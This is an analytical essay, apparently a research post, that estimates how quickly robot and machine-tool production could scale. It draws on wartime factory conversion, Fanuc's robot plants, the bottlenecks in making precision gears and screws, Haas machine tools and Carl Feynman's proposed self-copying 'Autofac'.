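Shulman cited the conversion of American factories to arms production in the Second World War as evidence that an industry can switch products on this scale. US carmakers sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year from 1935 to 1941 and 139 in 1943, according to San Jose State University. During the war they made 2.6 million military trucks, more than 600,000 jeeps and 49,000 tanks. They also made a tenth of the country's warplanes and well over half of its aircraft engines.

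These numbers allow a rough test of Shulman's assumption that a converted industry produces as many tonnes as before. If a truck weighed 3 tonnes, a jeep 1.1 and a tank 30, the vehicles came to about 10 million tonnes, or nearly 3 million a year over three and a half years. The cars of the late 1930s, at about 1.4 tonnes each, came to 4.6 million tonnes a year. So the industry produced more than half of its old tonnage in military vehicles, not counting engines, guns and bombs. For products that resemble cars, the assumption holds reasonably well.

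Some conversions were quick. General Motors set up its Eastern Aircraft Division in January 1942, using five plants that had stopped making cars and car parts. They produced their first Wildcat fighter that September and their first Avenger torpedo bomber in November. Both were existing designs from the aircraft maker Grumman.

But much of the output came from new plants. Chrysler built tanks in Warren, Michigan, in a factory that the government owned and the company ran. EBSCO describes this arrangement as common once the United States had entered the war. Ford built its B-24 bombers at Willow Run, a new plant of 3.5 million square feet. By the end of the war, the federal government owned about 90 per cent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. *Conversion*, a government pamphlet from 1942, classed enough machines and workers as convertible to produce $20 billion of goods a year.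 The goal for that year was $40 billion of war production, and the government was relying on special-purpose plants for much of the rest.

Car plants' existing machines were less useful the more a product differed from a car. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) describes car plants that converted with virtually no new machine tools, but also shows that aircraft engines were much harder to make. The connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's. When Ford began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, its existing tools met only a tenth of its needs. When it began making bombers, engineers from the aircraft maker Convair had to explain that it could not drill oversized holes in aluminium parts and adjust the fit by hand, as it did with car fenders (General Aviation News, 2020). Ford also had to redraw the whole aircraft, and did not reach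 its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944.

Aircraft makers were first short of factories and machine tools, then materials, then workers. They missed President Roosevelt's targets of 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943.

*Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), a newspaper report, describes a public debate between the president of General Motors and the union leader Walter Reuther over whether the carmakers could have moved faster. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, sides with critics of the mobilisation as a whole. American industrial output tripled, but Gropman argues that this was no miracle, given the country's abundant materials, large workforce and safety from bombing. The government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to settle on its final supervising agency. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, so industry had spare workers.

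Before the war, an aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car. Today's humanoids cost 13 to 22 times as much, which puts them closer to the bombers than to the trucks. The war record therefore supports a large and fairly fast conversion, though it would need a lot of new plant and take two or three years to reach full output. Retooling has not become much faster since. Denain and Rivière report that American carmakers need six to ten months to refit an assembly plant even for another model of car.

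### Todd's estimate

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). Building 80 kg robots instead of 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kg each, would give 1.7 billion robots a year for the same mass. Todd assumes a "conversion efficiency" of 50 per cent, which reduces this to about 840 million. Todd rounds that to a billion a year and suggests production could reach this rate "perhaps in under 5 years".

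The 50 per cent is a guess, and Todd asked readers who knew about manufacturing to improve on it. His cost estimates in the same post are more optimistic. He estimates that mass production would cut the cost of a robot from $100,000 to $10,000, and then perhaps to $1,000, because a robot contains about a tenth as much material as a car. He doubles this to $2,000 to allow for the parts that control fine movement. For an 80 kg robot, that is $25 a kilogram, the same as for an average American car, so the price gap would close completely under this estimate.

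One reader of Todd's post objected that the factory rarely limits production, that the flow of supplies more often does, and that workers still build precise, many-jointed machines by hand. The reader expected the conversion to take 20 years. In the LessWrong discussion, Todd passed on another objection, that making a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production. That figure looks too high. Optimus has a battery of about 2.3 kWh, so a billion of them would need about 2.3 billion kWh. Denain and Rivière put present battery production at 2 billion kWh a year, much of which already goes into cars.

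The five-year timeline is harder to defend. To go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in that time, output would have to grow tenfold every year. Denain and Rivière calculate that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during World War II, and tank production about 4.5-fold. Starting from 16,000 humanoids, makers would need almost 11 years to reach a billion a year at the fighter rate and more than 7 at the tank rate. Reaching 100 million a year would take about 8 and 6 years. Todd conceded to a commenter that wartime production had not quite grown tenfold a year for that long, but guessed that superintelligent AI could speed things up by a factor of 2 to 10.

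Denain and Rivière leave out such help and assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. New factories and precision gears would be the main limits.

### Conversion and replication

Converting the car industry would give robot production a one-time increase. If the converted industry made 100 million robots a year and none wore out, the world would have 100 million after one year, 200 million after two, 400 million after four, and 800 million after eight. Each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, whereas in an industrial explosion the doubling time would stay the same or shrink.

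A large stock of robots would still raise output a good deal. A billion of them working around the clock would put in about as many hours as 4 billion people on a 40-hour week, roughly doubling the world's labour. In the standard growth model, with labour's weight at 0.7, doubling labour without adding other machines raises output by 62 per cent. For output to keep growing at that pace, the robots would have to build more robot factories and the industries that supply them, neither of which converted car plants produce.

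Shulman separately asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another set. A firm normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of output. If industry has to double in one year, that year's output must cover the factory's whole cost, so the capital cost of each robot rises about tenfold. Shulman thought that larger scale, better technology and no longer paying for human mental work could cut costs by a factor of ten or more, which would cancel the increase. The robot industry could then double in less than a year, and later in months.

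Both tenfold figures are round guesses, but judging by Tesla's Shanghai plant, Shulman may not need savings that large. The plant and its suppliers have perhaps $56 billion of capital and produce $33 billion of cars a year. If they could make their own equipment instead, and that equipment cost about 40 per cent less, a year's output could replace the plants. This calculation leaves out construction time and assumes that firms now making car parts could make presses, machine tools and precision gears equally well.

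## Robot factories and the precision parts inside a robot

A car industry converted to making robots would still need machine tools, gears and buildings for its next plants. The Japanese firm Fanuc, which makes industrial robots and the computer controls for machine tools, tried early on to have robots make part of that equipment. In January 1981 it opened a plant near Mount Fuji where robots helped make other robots.

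*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that Fanuc's plant cost $38 million. Fanuc expected it to ship about $70 million of robots and other electronic equipment in its first year, which gives an own-value time by shipments of six and a half months. If value added was half of shipments, which is high but plausible for a firm as profitable as Fanuc, the own-value time was 13 months.

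Fanuc also expected the plant to reach $300 million a year within five years, using some of its own robots to expand. Dividing $38 million by $300 million gives less than seven weeks, but that leaves out whatever Fanuc would have spent on the expansion. Fanuc planned much slower growth than either figure suggests, since going from $70 million to $300 million in five years means doubling about every two years and five months.

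A study backed by Japan's trade ministry in the mid-1970s set "self-reproduction" as a goal for unmanned factories, in which a crew of ten would replace about 750 workers. According to Freitas and Merkle, people expected a feedback loop in which robots would make robots cheaper, cheaper robots would be put to more uses, and the extra demand would pay for more automation.

### What Fanuc made and what it bought

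*Fanuc Ltd*, a company history by Sun and Salamie, reports that robots and computer-controlled machine tools made the parts for new robots, while a staff of 100 maintained the machines and assembled the parts. A conventional plant would have needed 500 people. Fanuc's president, Seiuemon Inaba, said in 1981 that he dreamed of having a robot within four years that could help with the assembly.

Fanuc made its own controls and motors as well. By 1987 its motor plant had 70 workers and 130 robots and produced 18,000 motors a month, according to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987). The plant had cost $32 million, so if motors sold for at least $150 each, it shipped that value in motors within a year. Fanuc's engineers had redesigned the motors with far fewer parts to make automatic assembly possible. They later cut the number of parts in a motor controller from 1,070 to 573, and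 robots then assembled each controller in 6 minutes instead of 90.

Like other robot makers, Fanuc bought its steel, castings, bearings and chips. It still buys most of the precision gears for its robots' joints, many from the Japanese firm Nabtesco, but it now makes more of the rest itself. A machining factory at Tsukuba has 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. A conveyor carries the finished parts to the robot factory next door (Fanuc, *Tsukuba Machining Factory*). Another plant cuts, bends, welds and paints the controller cabinets automatically (Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* dates it to 2000). People still do some of the assembly. In the factory for one of Fanuc's machine tools, workers and robots assemble heavy units together.

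### What the plant achieved

In August 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported that Fanuc was about to double its output to around 185 robots a month. It was therefore making about 90 a month, two and a half years after the plant opened. Even at $50,000 each, a year's output of robots would have been worth only $55 million, though the plant also made other equipment.

Freitas and Merkle repeat a claim that the plant failed economically, closed, and was reborn in 1998. That is hard to reconcile with other accounts. In 1987 Fortune reported that robots worked through the night at the Mount Fuji complex and that Fanuc's pre-tax profit was 28 per cent of sales in a bad year. Sun and Salamie write that by the early 1990s Fanuc's "lights out" plant could make 1,000 robots a month. Fanuc may have replaced the original line, but it kept using robots to make robots.

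Fanuc's output continued to grow at an ordinary pace, doubling every seven years. It rose from 185 robots a month to about 8,000 over the 38 years to around 2021, when the company had capacity for 11,000 a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot*.

The world's stock of industrial robots has grown at about the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar put its latest doubling at six years, but growth has since slowed a little. The stock rose from 2.44 million in 2018 to 5 million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a doubling time of six years and nine months. At 2025's growth rate of 9 per cent, the next doubling would take eight years.

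### The newest humanoid plants

Humanoid makers have announced much faster growth, but most of it hasn't happened yet. The American firm Figure said in March 2025 that the first line at its BotQ plant could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. In January 2026 Tesla said it would stop making its Model S and Model X cars in California and use the space for a line that would eventually make a million Optimus robots a year. Tesla had aimed to make about 5,000 in 2025 but fell far short. The Chinese firm AgiBot, one of the largest producers, completed its 5,000th robot across all models in December 2025.

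How long such a plant takes to produce its own value depends heavily on how much of its capacity it uses. At $20,000 per robot, 12,000 humanoids a year would bring in $240 million. A plant with that capacity could cost up to $130 million and still match the six and a half months of Fanuc's 1981 plan. If it ran at a twentieth of capacity, as Agility's RoboFab roughly does, the time would rise to almost 11 years.

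Fanuc is expanding cautiously. It is spending $90 million on land and a 78,000-square-metre building in Michigan, due for completion in late 2027, according to its *Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026). The company describes the site as space for a "potential expansion" of robot production, so the machinery would presumably cost extra.

### Why robots making robots did not take off

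A shortage of robots never held back the robot factory. In 1987 Fanuc's whole Mount Fuji complex used just over 400 robots. A few years later Fanuc could make 1,000 a month, and at that rate it could have replaced them all in under two weeks.

Weak demand explains much of the slow growth. World sales of industrial robots were only $160 million in 1982 and $380 million in 1986, according to an analyst cited in Fortune. If the Fanuc plant had reached sales of $300 million a year on schedule, all from robots, it would have needed almost 80 per cent of the world market. Instead, General Motors cut its orders, and Fanuc's total sales fell by 29 per cent in the year to March 1987.

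Demand for robots was still limited in 2025. Fanuc sold ¥379 billion of robots, about $2.5 billion, in the year to March 2026. Across the whole company, it invested ¥22 billion, less than half its depreciation, and paid about ¥100 billion in dividends, 60 per cent of its profit. If it had expected to sell everything its robots could build, it would probably have put more of that money into new plant.

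The expected feedback from cheaper robots has been weak too. The federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) reports that customers installed 422,271 robots worth $16.5 billion in 2018, or about $39,000 each. By 2024 they were installing about 540,000 a year, worth $16.7 billion according to its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), or around $31,000 each. Lower prices attracted more buyers, but only enough to keep total spending roughly level. Some of the fall in average price probably reflects a shift towards smaller and Chinese-made robots.

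But demand was weak largely because robots could replace so little labour. Binder notes that industrial robots have long had stronger and more precise arms than humans, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that could fully replace a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of round-the-clock work. *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar estimate, in which a $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. If existing robots had paid for themselves anywhere near this quickly, customers would have bought far more of them.

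Both calculations value the robot's work at human wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. They show why investors would rush in at first, but give little indication of how fast robot factories could physically copy themselves. *The Industrial Explosion* gives a final estimate of about a year, instead of five months, after allowing for the cost of new factories.

Labour outside the production line was also scarce. Of the 1,700 people at Fanuc's complex in 1987, fewer than 400 were production workers. The rest were research engineers, administrators and salespeople. Fanuc had removed most of the people from the factory floor, but doubling the business would still have required about 1,300 more non-production staff, plus more engineers to install robots at customers' plants. Freitas and Merkle note that firms had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes one product at a time.

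Shortages of bought-in parts are the least convincing explanation for the past. Fanuc had spare capacity for much of the period, which suggests that it could get the gears and bearings it needed. This is little evidence of what would happen if demand rose a hundredfold.

Demand for robots seems to have begun to outrun supply. From July to September 2026, Japanese manufacturers took orders for 67,003 robots, 36 per cent more than a year earlier, but production rose by only 8 per cent, to 51,414. These figures come from the Japan Robot Association's quarterly statistics, *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (JARA, 2026), and include machines that place components on circuit boards. Fanuc's orders for all products rose by 37 per cent to a record ¥282 billion in the quarter to June, yet it raised its profit forecast for the year by only about 3 per cent. *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook* (Chiang, 2026) attributes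 the small increase to costs and supply bottlenecks.

Fanuc's *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2026) adds that most customers using its robots with the newest AI are still running trials, and that the company expects a large increase in demand soon. If demand does grow that much, the supply of parts will matter much more than it did in the 1980s.

### How a robot's joint is made

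An electric motor works best at thousands of turns a minute, but a robot's elbow needs to turn slowly and with great force. The gear between the motor and the joint must reduce the speed by a factor of 50 to 200 without adding much weight or looseness. Ordinary gears have small gaps between their teeth, which would let the arm wobble each time it changed direction.

Most small robot joints that need high accuracy use a strain-wave gear, often known by the brand name Harmonic Drive. A thin steel cup with, say, 200 teeth around the outside of its rim sits inside a rigid ring with 202 teeth. An oval plug inside the cup, with a flexible ball bearing around it, pushes the rim outwards at two opposite points, so that the teeth mesh only there. Each time the motor turns the plug once, the cup moves back by two teeth, so the motor has to turn 100 times to turn the joint once.

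To make the cup, a manufacturer forges or turns a blank from alloy steel, heat-treats it, and machines the wall down to a few tenths of a millimetre. A gear-cutting machine then cuts teeth about half a millimetre high. Many makers also blast the surface with small steel balls to help it resist fatigue, because the rim bends twice with each turn of the motor. At 2,000 turns a minute, it bends 4,000 times a minute. Grinding machines finish the oval plug and the bearing. Cutting the teeth takes minutes, but the heat treatment, grinding, matching and testing take much longer.

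A good strain-wave gear positions the joint to within about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. An error of one arcminute moves the end of a 60-centimetre arm by 0.17 millimetres.

Large industrial robots mostly use cycloidal gears, which withstand shocks better. An off-centre shaft makes a lobed disc wobble inside a ring of steel pins. If the ring has 40 pins and the disc has 39 lobes, the disc turns by one lobe for each turn of the shaft. For every pin to carry its share of the load, the maker has to grind the disc, the shaft and the holes to within a few thousandths of a millimetre.

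Planetary roller screws turn rotation into a straight push. Tesla's published Optimus design has 28 main actuators, of which half rotate and half push. In a roller screw, a threaded shaft runs through a nut, with threaded rollers between them to carry the load. All three parts need accurate threads, and the nut's internal threads are particularly awkward to make because the grinding wheel has to fit inside it.

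| Part | Typical precision | Machines that make the critical surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave gear | About 1 arcminute at the joint | Gear cutters, cam and bearing grinders |
| Cycloidal gear | A few micrometres on the disc and shaft | Profile and bore grinders |
| Planetary roller screw | 6 to 23 micrometres of error over 300 mm of thread | External and internal thread grinders |
| Ball bearing | Balls round to about 0.1 micrometres | Race grinders, ball-lapping machines |
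| Encoder, which measures the joint's angle | About 10 arcseconds for a common type | Etching equipment for the disc, a chip to read it |

Few firms make the highest-quality gears. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan has long led in strain-wave gears, and China's Leaderdrive is a growing rival. Nabtesco says it supplies about 60 per cent of the joint gears for medium and large industrial robots. The grinding machines also come from a small group of specialists, including Reishauer in Switzerland, Drake in the United States and Qinchuan in China, which also makes robot gears.

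### Small by weight, and still able to stop production

These parts make up a modest share of a robot's mass. Strain-wave gears of suitable sizes weigh between 0.1 and 0.9 kg. If 14 gears weigh 4 kg, 14 roller screws weigh 4 kg, and separate bearings and encoders weigh 2 kg, the total is 10 kg, a sixth of a 60 kg humanoid. The cost is less certain. At $200 per gear, $400 per screw and $50 for the bearings and encoder at each joint, the parts would cost about $9,800, or 28 per cent of the $35,000 that Bank of America estimated for all the parts of a Chinese humanoid.

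They are a far smaller share of an automated economy, where most capital would be buildings, power stations and ordinary machinery. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would not slow growth much. If he is right, an economy could make precision gears very inefficiently and still grow almost as fast.

That answers the objection about cost, but not the question of time. A robot missing a gear is useless, however little the gear weighs. The growth rate depends on cost alone only when the economy already has the right mix of machines, which today's economy does not. Binder accepts that the machine tools needed to build robots are in short supply, and expects robot production to take a few years to reach tens of millions.

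Suppose manufacturers want to make 100 million humanoids a year, the low end of what a converted car industry might produce, each with 14 roller screws. If each screw needs an hour on a grinder, they would need 1.4 billion machine-hours a year, or roughly 200,000 grinders running 7,000 hours each. The grinders would cost $100 billion at $500,000 apiece, while the robots would sell for $2 trillion a year at $20,000 each.

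But thread grinding is a small industry. If the world now makes 1,000 suitable grinders a year, which is a guess, and the makers double their output every year, delivering 200,000 will take between seven and eight years. If they triple it every year, it will take between five and six.

Faster production methods would help more than faster expansion. Whirling, which uses a ring of hard cutting tools, can cut the threads of a hardened screw in minutes, and rolling is even faster. If such methods reduced the machine time per screw from an hour to six minutes, 20,000 machines would be enough, and machine makers who doubled their output every year could supply them in about four and a half years. Carmakers already use mass-produced ball screws, a simpler relative of the roller screw, in electric steering and brakes, accepting looser tolerances for a much lower price.

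### Can the makers expand?

Very precise parts can be made in large numbers, as bearings are. The balls in a good bearing are round to about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and manufacturers produce them by the billion. They grind and polish thousands at a time between heavy plates, so each ball costs little. No comparable method exists for the thread inside a nut, but the bearing industry needed many decades and a very large market to develop its methods.

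Gear makers faced a sudden rise in demand in 2017 and 2018, when robot orders surged and buyers of strain-wave and cycloidal gears had to wait months for delivery. Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco added capacity, while Leaderdrive and other Chinese firms took some of the customers the two companies could not serve. Orders then fell in 2019. The episode suggests that gear makers can respond to a shortage within a year or two. However, they grew by only tens of per cent, and they bought the extra machine tools from an industry that was not itself trying to double.

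The slump afterwards also gave gear makers a reason to be careful. A company that builds too much capacity has to pay for it for years, so it may prefer a long queue of customers to a new factory. Guaranteed orders would make it more willing to expand. Governments gave such guarantees to aircraft makers in the Second World War, and a carmaker planning a million humanoids a year could do the same for its suppliers.

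The best-known shortage in humanoid production so far has been of the rare-earth magnets used in motors, rather than of gears. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that China's export restrictions on these magnets had affected Optimus. Magnets don't have to be made to micrometre tolerances, but most of their makers are in China. The bottlenecks that Chiang reports at Fanuc could also be in chips or motors, so they don't by themselves show that gears are scarce.

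### Designing around the precision parts

In *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argues that advanced factories would have little use for humanoids. He considers a product that takes 1,000 separate motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could do the work, but so could a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

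A device that makes one motion can often use a cam or an air cylinder instead of a precision gear. Much of today's mass production already works this way. But somebody has to design and build 1,000 different devices, and Drexler expects AI to take over the design. He cites a Chinese maker of chess-playing robots, whose arm would have pushed the price to about $40,000. The company says it used AI in its engineering and brought the cost down to $1,000.

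Drexler regards the assembly of such one-off machinery as a minor problem because it happens rarely compared with the production that follows. But it would be common in an industrial explosion. An economy that doubles every year puts most of its output into new machinery, so assembling production lines would be one of its biggest jobs. Drexler answers that at very large scale it would be worthwhile to mass-produce the production machines too. That seems right for common types, such as conveyors and presses, but less so for equipment that each factory needs only once.

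Robots can also do without the parts that are hardest to make. Unitree's G1 humanoid mostly uses ordinary planetary gears with fairly large motors, which is one reason for its low price. Its arms lift only 2 or 3 kg, so for now the cheaper design is also weaker.

Binder also argues that AI should be able to control crude hardware well enough to do skilled work, since people can. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s. A robot that watches its own hand can correct an error of ten arcminutes, which is less than 2 millimetres at the end of a 60-centimetre arm, as a person does when threading a needle.

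Better control can correct a steady error, but free play in a gear still makes the arm shake when it changes direction, so the robot has to slow down. Working by remote manipulator is usually much slower than working by hand. Better control also does little to reduce wear. Harmonic Drive Systems rates its standard gears for a tenth to fail within 7,000 or 10,000 hours at full rated load, depending on the series. A robot working day and night runs for 8,760 hours a year. Most joints carry lighter loads and last much longer, but cruder gears would probably wear out sooner. An economy that doubles yearly would have to replace them while also making gears for new robots.

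The robot does not need to be as accurate as the parts it helps to make. The accuracy of a ground thread comes from the grinder's spindle and slides, so a fairly clumsy robot can load a blank, start the machine and take out a finished screw. Capable control could therefore reduce the precision needed in robots a good deal, but it would leave the need for precise machine tools almost unchanged.

### What would settle it

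The most useful evidence would be delivery times for thread, gear and bearing grinders as orders rise. A long delivery time includes both the wait in a queue and the time it takes to build and test the machine. A queue means the maker has too little capacity, which investment can fix. The time to build and test is a true lag that more orders will not shorten.

Suppose that the precision industry, including its suppliers, has an own-value time of one year and reinvests everything. If new machines start work one year after their makers produce the parts, the formula for growth with a construction lag gives a doubling time of about 15 months. A two-year lag lengthens this to 20 months, and a three-year lag to two years. Slow delivery would rule out doubling in a month, but even with a three-year lag the industry could grow much faster than the machine-tool trade ever has.

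It would also help to measure how long humanoids with cheap gears last in factories that run them day and night, and what share of the parts from a newly opened gear or screw plant pass inspection in its first year. If new plants match the quality of Nabtesco or Harmonic Drive Systems within months, the skill is mostly in machines that anyone can buy. If they take five years, much of the skill is in the workers' experience, and AI would have to learn it before the industry could grow quickly.

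## A machine shop that copies itself

A machine shop fits the argument much better than a car plant, which does not make presses, or Fanuc's robot factory, which consisted only partly of robots. The shop's lathes spin a piece of metal against a cutting tool, its mills move a spinning tool across the metal, and its grinders give a finer finish. These machines consist mostly of metal parts shaped by other lathes, mills and grinders, so a tonne of the shop's output can be a tonne of new machine-shop equipment.

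Freitas and Merkle mention a 1970 description of an automatic lathe that could reproduce itself, and say the concept was older still. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, by the engineer Carl Feynman (2024), gives the most detailed recent version. It describes an "Autofac", a name from science fiction, which is a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kg. The shed holds a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a mill, a lathe, a tool grinder, a small oven for hardening steel, and attachments for jobs such as winding motors and grinding bearing balls. An AI in a distant data centre runs it over Wi-Fi. Someone puts in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and about a month later a second Autofac stands next to the first, along with a can of scrap and used lubricant.

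### From a year to five weeks

Feynman begins by asking how long one machinist would take to build a copy of an ordinary full-sized machine shop. He takes the total weight and price of the machines, treats them as mostly steel, subtracts the cost of the steel, and assumes the rest of the price went to labour. This overstates the labour, because prices also cover transport, marketing and profit. He estimates about a year, and a professional machinist he consulted agreed.

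The post doesn't give the prices, but we can do a similar calculation for Haas Automation, a large Californian maker of machine tools. Haas builds over 1,300 machines a month and takes in more than $1.2 billion a year, according to Industrial Equipment News, which is about $77,000 per machine. The dealer Phillips Corporation lists the shipping weight of one common model, the VF-2SS mill, as 3,539 kg. If that weight is typical, machine tools cost about $22 a kilogram. Feynman's full-sized shop weighs 6,250 kg, so it would cost about $136,000, including $9,000 for steel at $1.50 a kilogram. The rest would employ a machinist for 19 months at $80,000 a year. This method overstates labour, so a year of work is a reasonable estimate.

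Feynman then makes three adjustments.

| Step | Change | Time to make a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sized shop, human machinist | | 52 weeks |
| A robot works without sleep or rest | Divide by 4 | 13 weeks |
| The robot is clumsier than a person | Multiply by 2 | 26 weeks |
| Everything is a fifth of the size | Divide by 5 | 5.2 weeks |

The copy starts work only when it is complete, so the doubling time is the full five weeks. Ten doublings a year would turn one Autofac into about 1,000 after a year and a billion after three.

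In a later online comment, Feynman also attributes part of the gain to shorter-lived machines, although the calculation in the post has no separate factor for them. He expects an Autofac to wear out after making at least seven copies, which takes about eight months. That lifespan would be terrible for an ordinary machine tool, but it hardly affects growth this fast. If every Autofac broke down right after its seventh copy, their number would grow by a factor of 1.992 every five weeks instead of 2. Even if each made only three copies, the doubling time would be just under six weeks. A designer could therefore choose lighter, less durable parts whenever they were quicker to make.

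### How long a real machine tool takes

Haas uses machine tools to make machine tools, so its plant offers a direct check. In 1997 about 150 machine tools there made the parts for just over 300 new machines a month, and the plant had capacity for twice as many, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Haas Has New Plant, New Machines, New Uptime Guarantee*. A quarter of the 150 were Haas's own products. A decade later the share was more than half, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Always In The Learning Mode*.

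So the plant took about two weeks to make as many machine tools as it used. This is the best real example of Hanson's "few weeks", if only the machine tools are counted. Including the 39,000-square-metre building would raise the own-mass time to about three years, if the building weighed a tonne per square metre. But the building cost only $20 million, and at $60,000 per machine the plant would have shipped $20 million worth of machines in five weeks, so mass is an even worse guide here than it was for cars.

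If each of the 150 machine tools ran for 500 hours a month, a new machine took 250 machine-hours to make, or 125 with the plant at capacity. Assembly took about five days. The plant and its offices employed about 600 people, or roughly 320 working hours per machine. Haas Automation (2025) gives a workforce of 1,700, which at 1,300 machines a month is about 210 working hours per machine.

Very little of the machining time goes into removing metal in bulk. As a rule of thumb, one horsepower cuts away a cubic inch of mild steel a minute. The VF-2SS has a 30-horsepower spindle, so at full power it could remove about 230 kg an hour, or its own weight in 15 hours. The castings for a new machine arrive close to their final shape. If they need 500 kg removed, that would take about two hours at full power. The other hundred or more hours go into light finishing cuts, drilling, grinding, and changing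 tools and workpieces.

Feynman's full-sized shop weighs a little less than two VF-2SS mills. At Haas's rate, making it would take at most 500 machine-hours, or three weeks of continuous running on a single machine. Feynman allows 26 weeks, so his shop could be much slower and less specialised than Haas and still finish in time.

However, the comparison covers only the parts Haas makes itself. Haas cuts its own gears but, like other builders, buys bearings, motors and chips. Builders may also import many of their parts. According to a presentation in the California State Assembly's *Manufacturing in California* (2012), the Japanese firm Mori Seiki was opening a machine-tool plant in Davis and wanted 45 per cent of the parts for one model to come from the United States, but had secured only 30 per cent. The spindle units and servo motors came from Japan.

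Like Fanuc, Haas has been limited by demand and has grown far more slowly than its machines would have allowed. Its output rose from about 300 machines a month in 1997 to over 1,000 in 2006, a doubling time of five years. Output was only a little higher in 2014, when Haas built 14,000 machines (about 1,170 a month), according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2015). In April 2025 Haas cut production because new tariffs had reduced demand.

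### Why smaller machines should be faster

Most of the speed in Feynman's proposal comes from the machines' small size. If a mill is N times smaller in every direction and its tool moves through the metal at the same speed, each cut is N times narrower and N times shallower, so the mill removes 1/N² as much metal per second. But a copy of the mill contains 1/N³ as much metal, so making it takes 1/N as long. The cutting forces and the cross-sections of the parts that resist them both shrink by a factor of N², so the machine bends by the same proportion as before.

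Replication time T is therefore proportional to length, and mass M to length cubed:

T ∝ M^(1/3)

A shop's replication time grows with the cube root of its mass, so a shop 125 times lighter copies itself five times faster. Freitas and Merkle give the same relation for hypothetical factories that assemble products from molecules, in which doubling every dimension multiplies the mass by eight but the output by only four. In plants and animals, replication time grows with the fourth root of mass. A thousandfold increase in mass makes replication 10 times slower under the cube-root relation and 5.6 times slower under the fourth-root relation.

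Haas also makes small mills, which allow a test. The table compares a full-sized mill with the Office Mill 2, using figures from the University of Rijeka's *HAAS Office Mill 2*. The full-sized column combines the weight and spindle of the VF-2SS with the travel and tool-change times that Techspex lists for a Haas mill of that size. The Office Mill 2's working volume is 6.7 times smaller, or an average of 1.9 times smaller in each direction.

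| | Full-sized mill | Office mill, predicted | Office mill, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindle speed (turns per minute) | 12,000 | 22,600 | 30,000 |
| Fastest table movement (metres per minute) | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Tool change (seconds) | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Spindle power (kW) | 22.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Weight (kg) | 3,539 | 530 | 680 |

The small mill's spindle and tool changer are even faster than the scaling rule predicts, and its table moves at three quarters of the predicted speed. But the mill has less power and more weight than the rule predicts. At full power, it would take slightly longer than the big mill to cut away its own weight in metal, while the rule predicts it would take about half as long. Since most machining is light work, the speeds probably matter more than the power, and the comparison supports a good part of Feynman's claim.

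A mill at the one-fifth scale Feynman proposes does worse. Haas Automation's *Desktop Mill* has about a fifth of the full-sized mill's sideways travel, but it weighs 164 kg, nearly six times the predicted 28 kg. It cuts at up to 3.6 metres a minute, compared with 16.5 for the large mill, so it takes almost as long to cross its own table. This doesn't refute Feynman, because the desktop mill is a training machine not designed for speed, but his fivefold gain still has no commercial example.

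### What does not scale

Feynman names some exceptions, including ovens and electric motors. A small oven has more wall for its volume, so it loses heat faster. If the insulation is also five times thinner, an oven five times smaller needs 25 times as much power per litre to stay hot. With the same current in each square millimetre of wire, a motor five times smaller has 625 times less torque, but its job needs only 125 times less. Designers can use a relatively larger motor or a stronger current, which is possible because small motors cool more easily but wastes electricity. Feynman considers both problems tolerable because ovens and motors make up a small part of the shop.

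Tolerances are a harder case, because a part five times smaller needs a fit five times tighter to work equally well. One Haas machine from 1997 was accurate to about 5 micrometres, so its fifth-scale copy would have to be accurate to about 1 micrometre. Dust and the rounded edge of a cutting tool don't shrink with the machine. The physicist Richard Feynman, Carl's father, recognised the problem in 1959, when he proposed a machine shop that would build a copy of itself at a quarter of the size, and then another at a quarter of that. Freitas and Merkle quote his warning that each stage would need its precision improved. He suggested lapping, or rubbing parts together with fine abrasive until the high spots wear away.

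When a commenter asked whether each generation would be less accurate than the last, Carl Feynman answered that toolmakers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that the robot could use their methods a little in every generation. This is a convincing argument that accuracy can be maintained, but lapping and checking are slow, and the estimate doesn't include separate time for them.

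Some steps take as long for a small part as for a large one. Hardened steel may need an hour or two of tempering at any size. The robot's handwork speeds up fivefold only if the AI can also see, decide and correct mistakes five times faster. The Autofac takes a little over seven weeks to copy itself if a tenth of the full-sized shop's 26 weeks goes into steps that do not speed up, and more than ten weeks if a quarter does.

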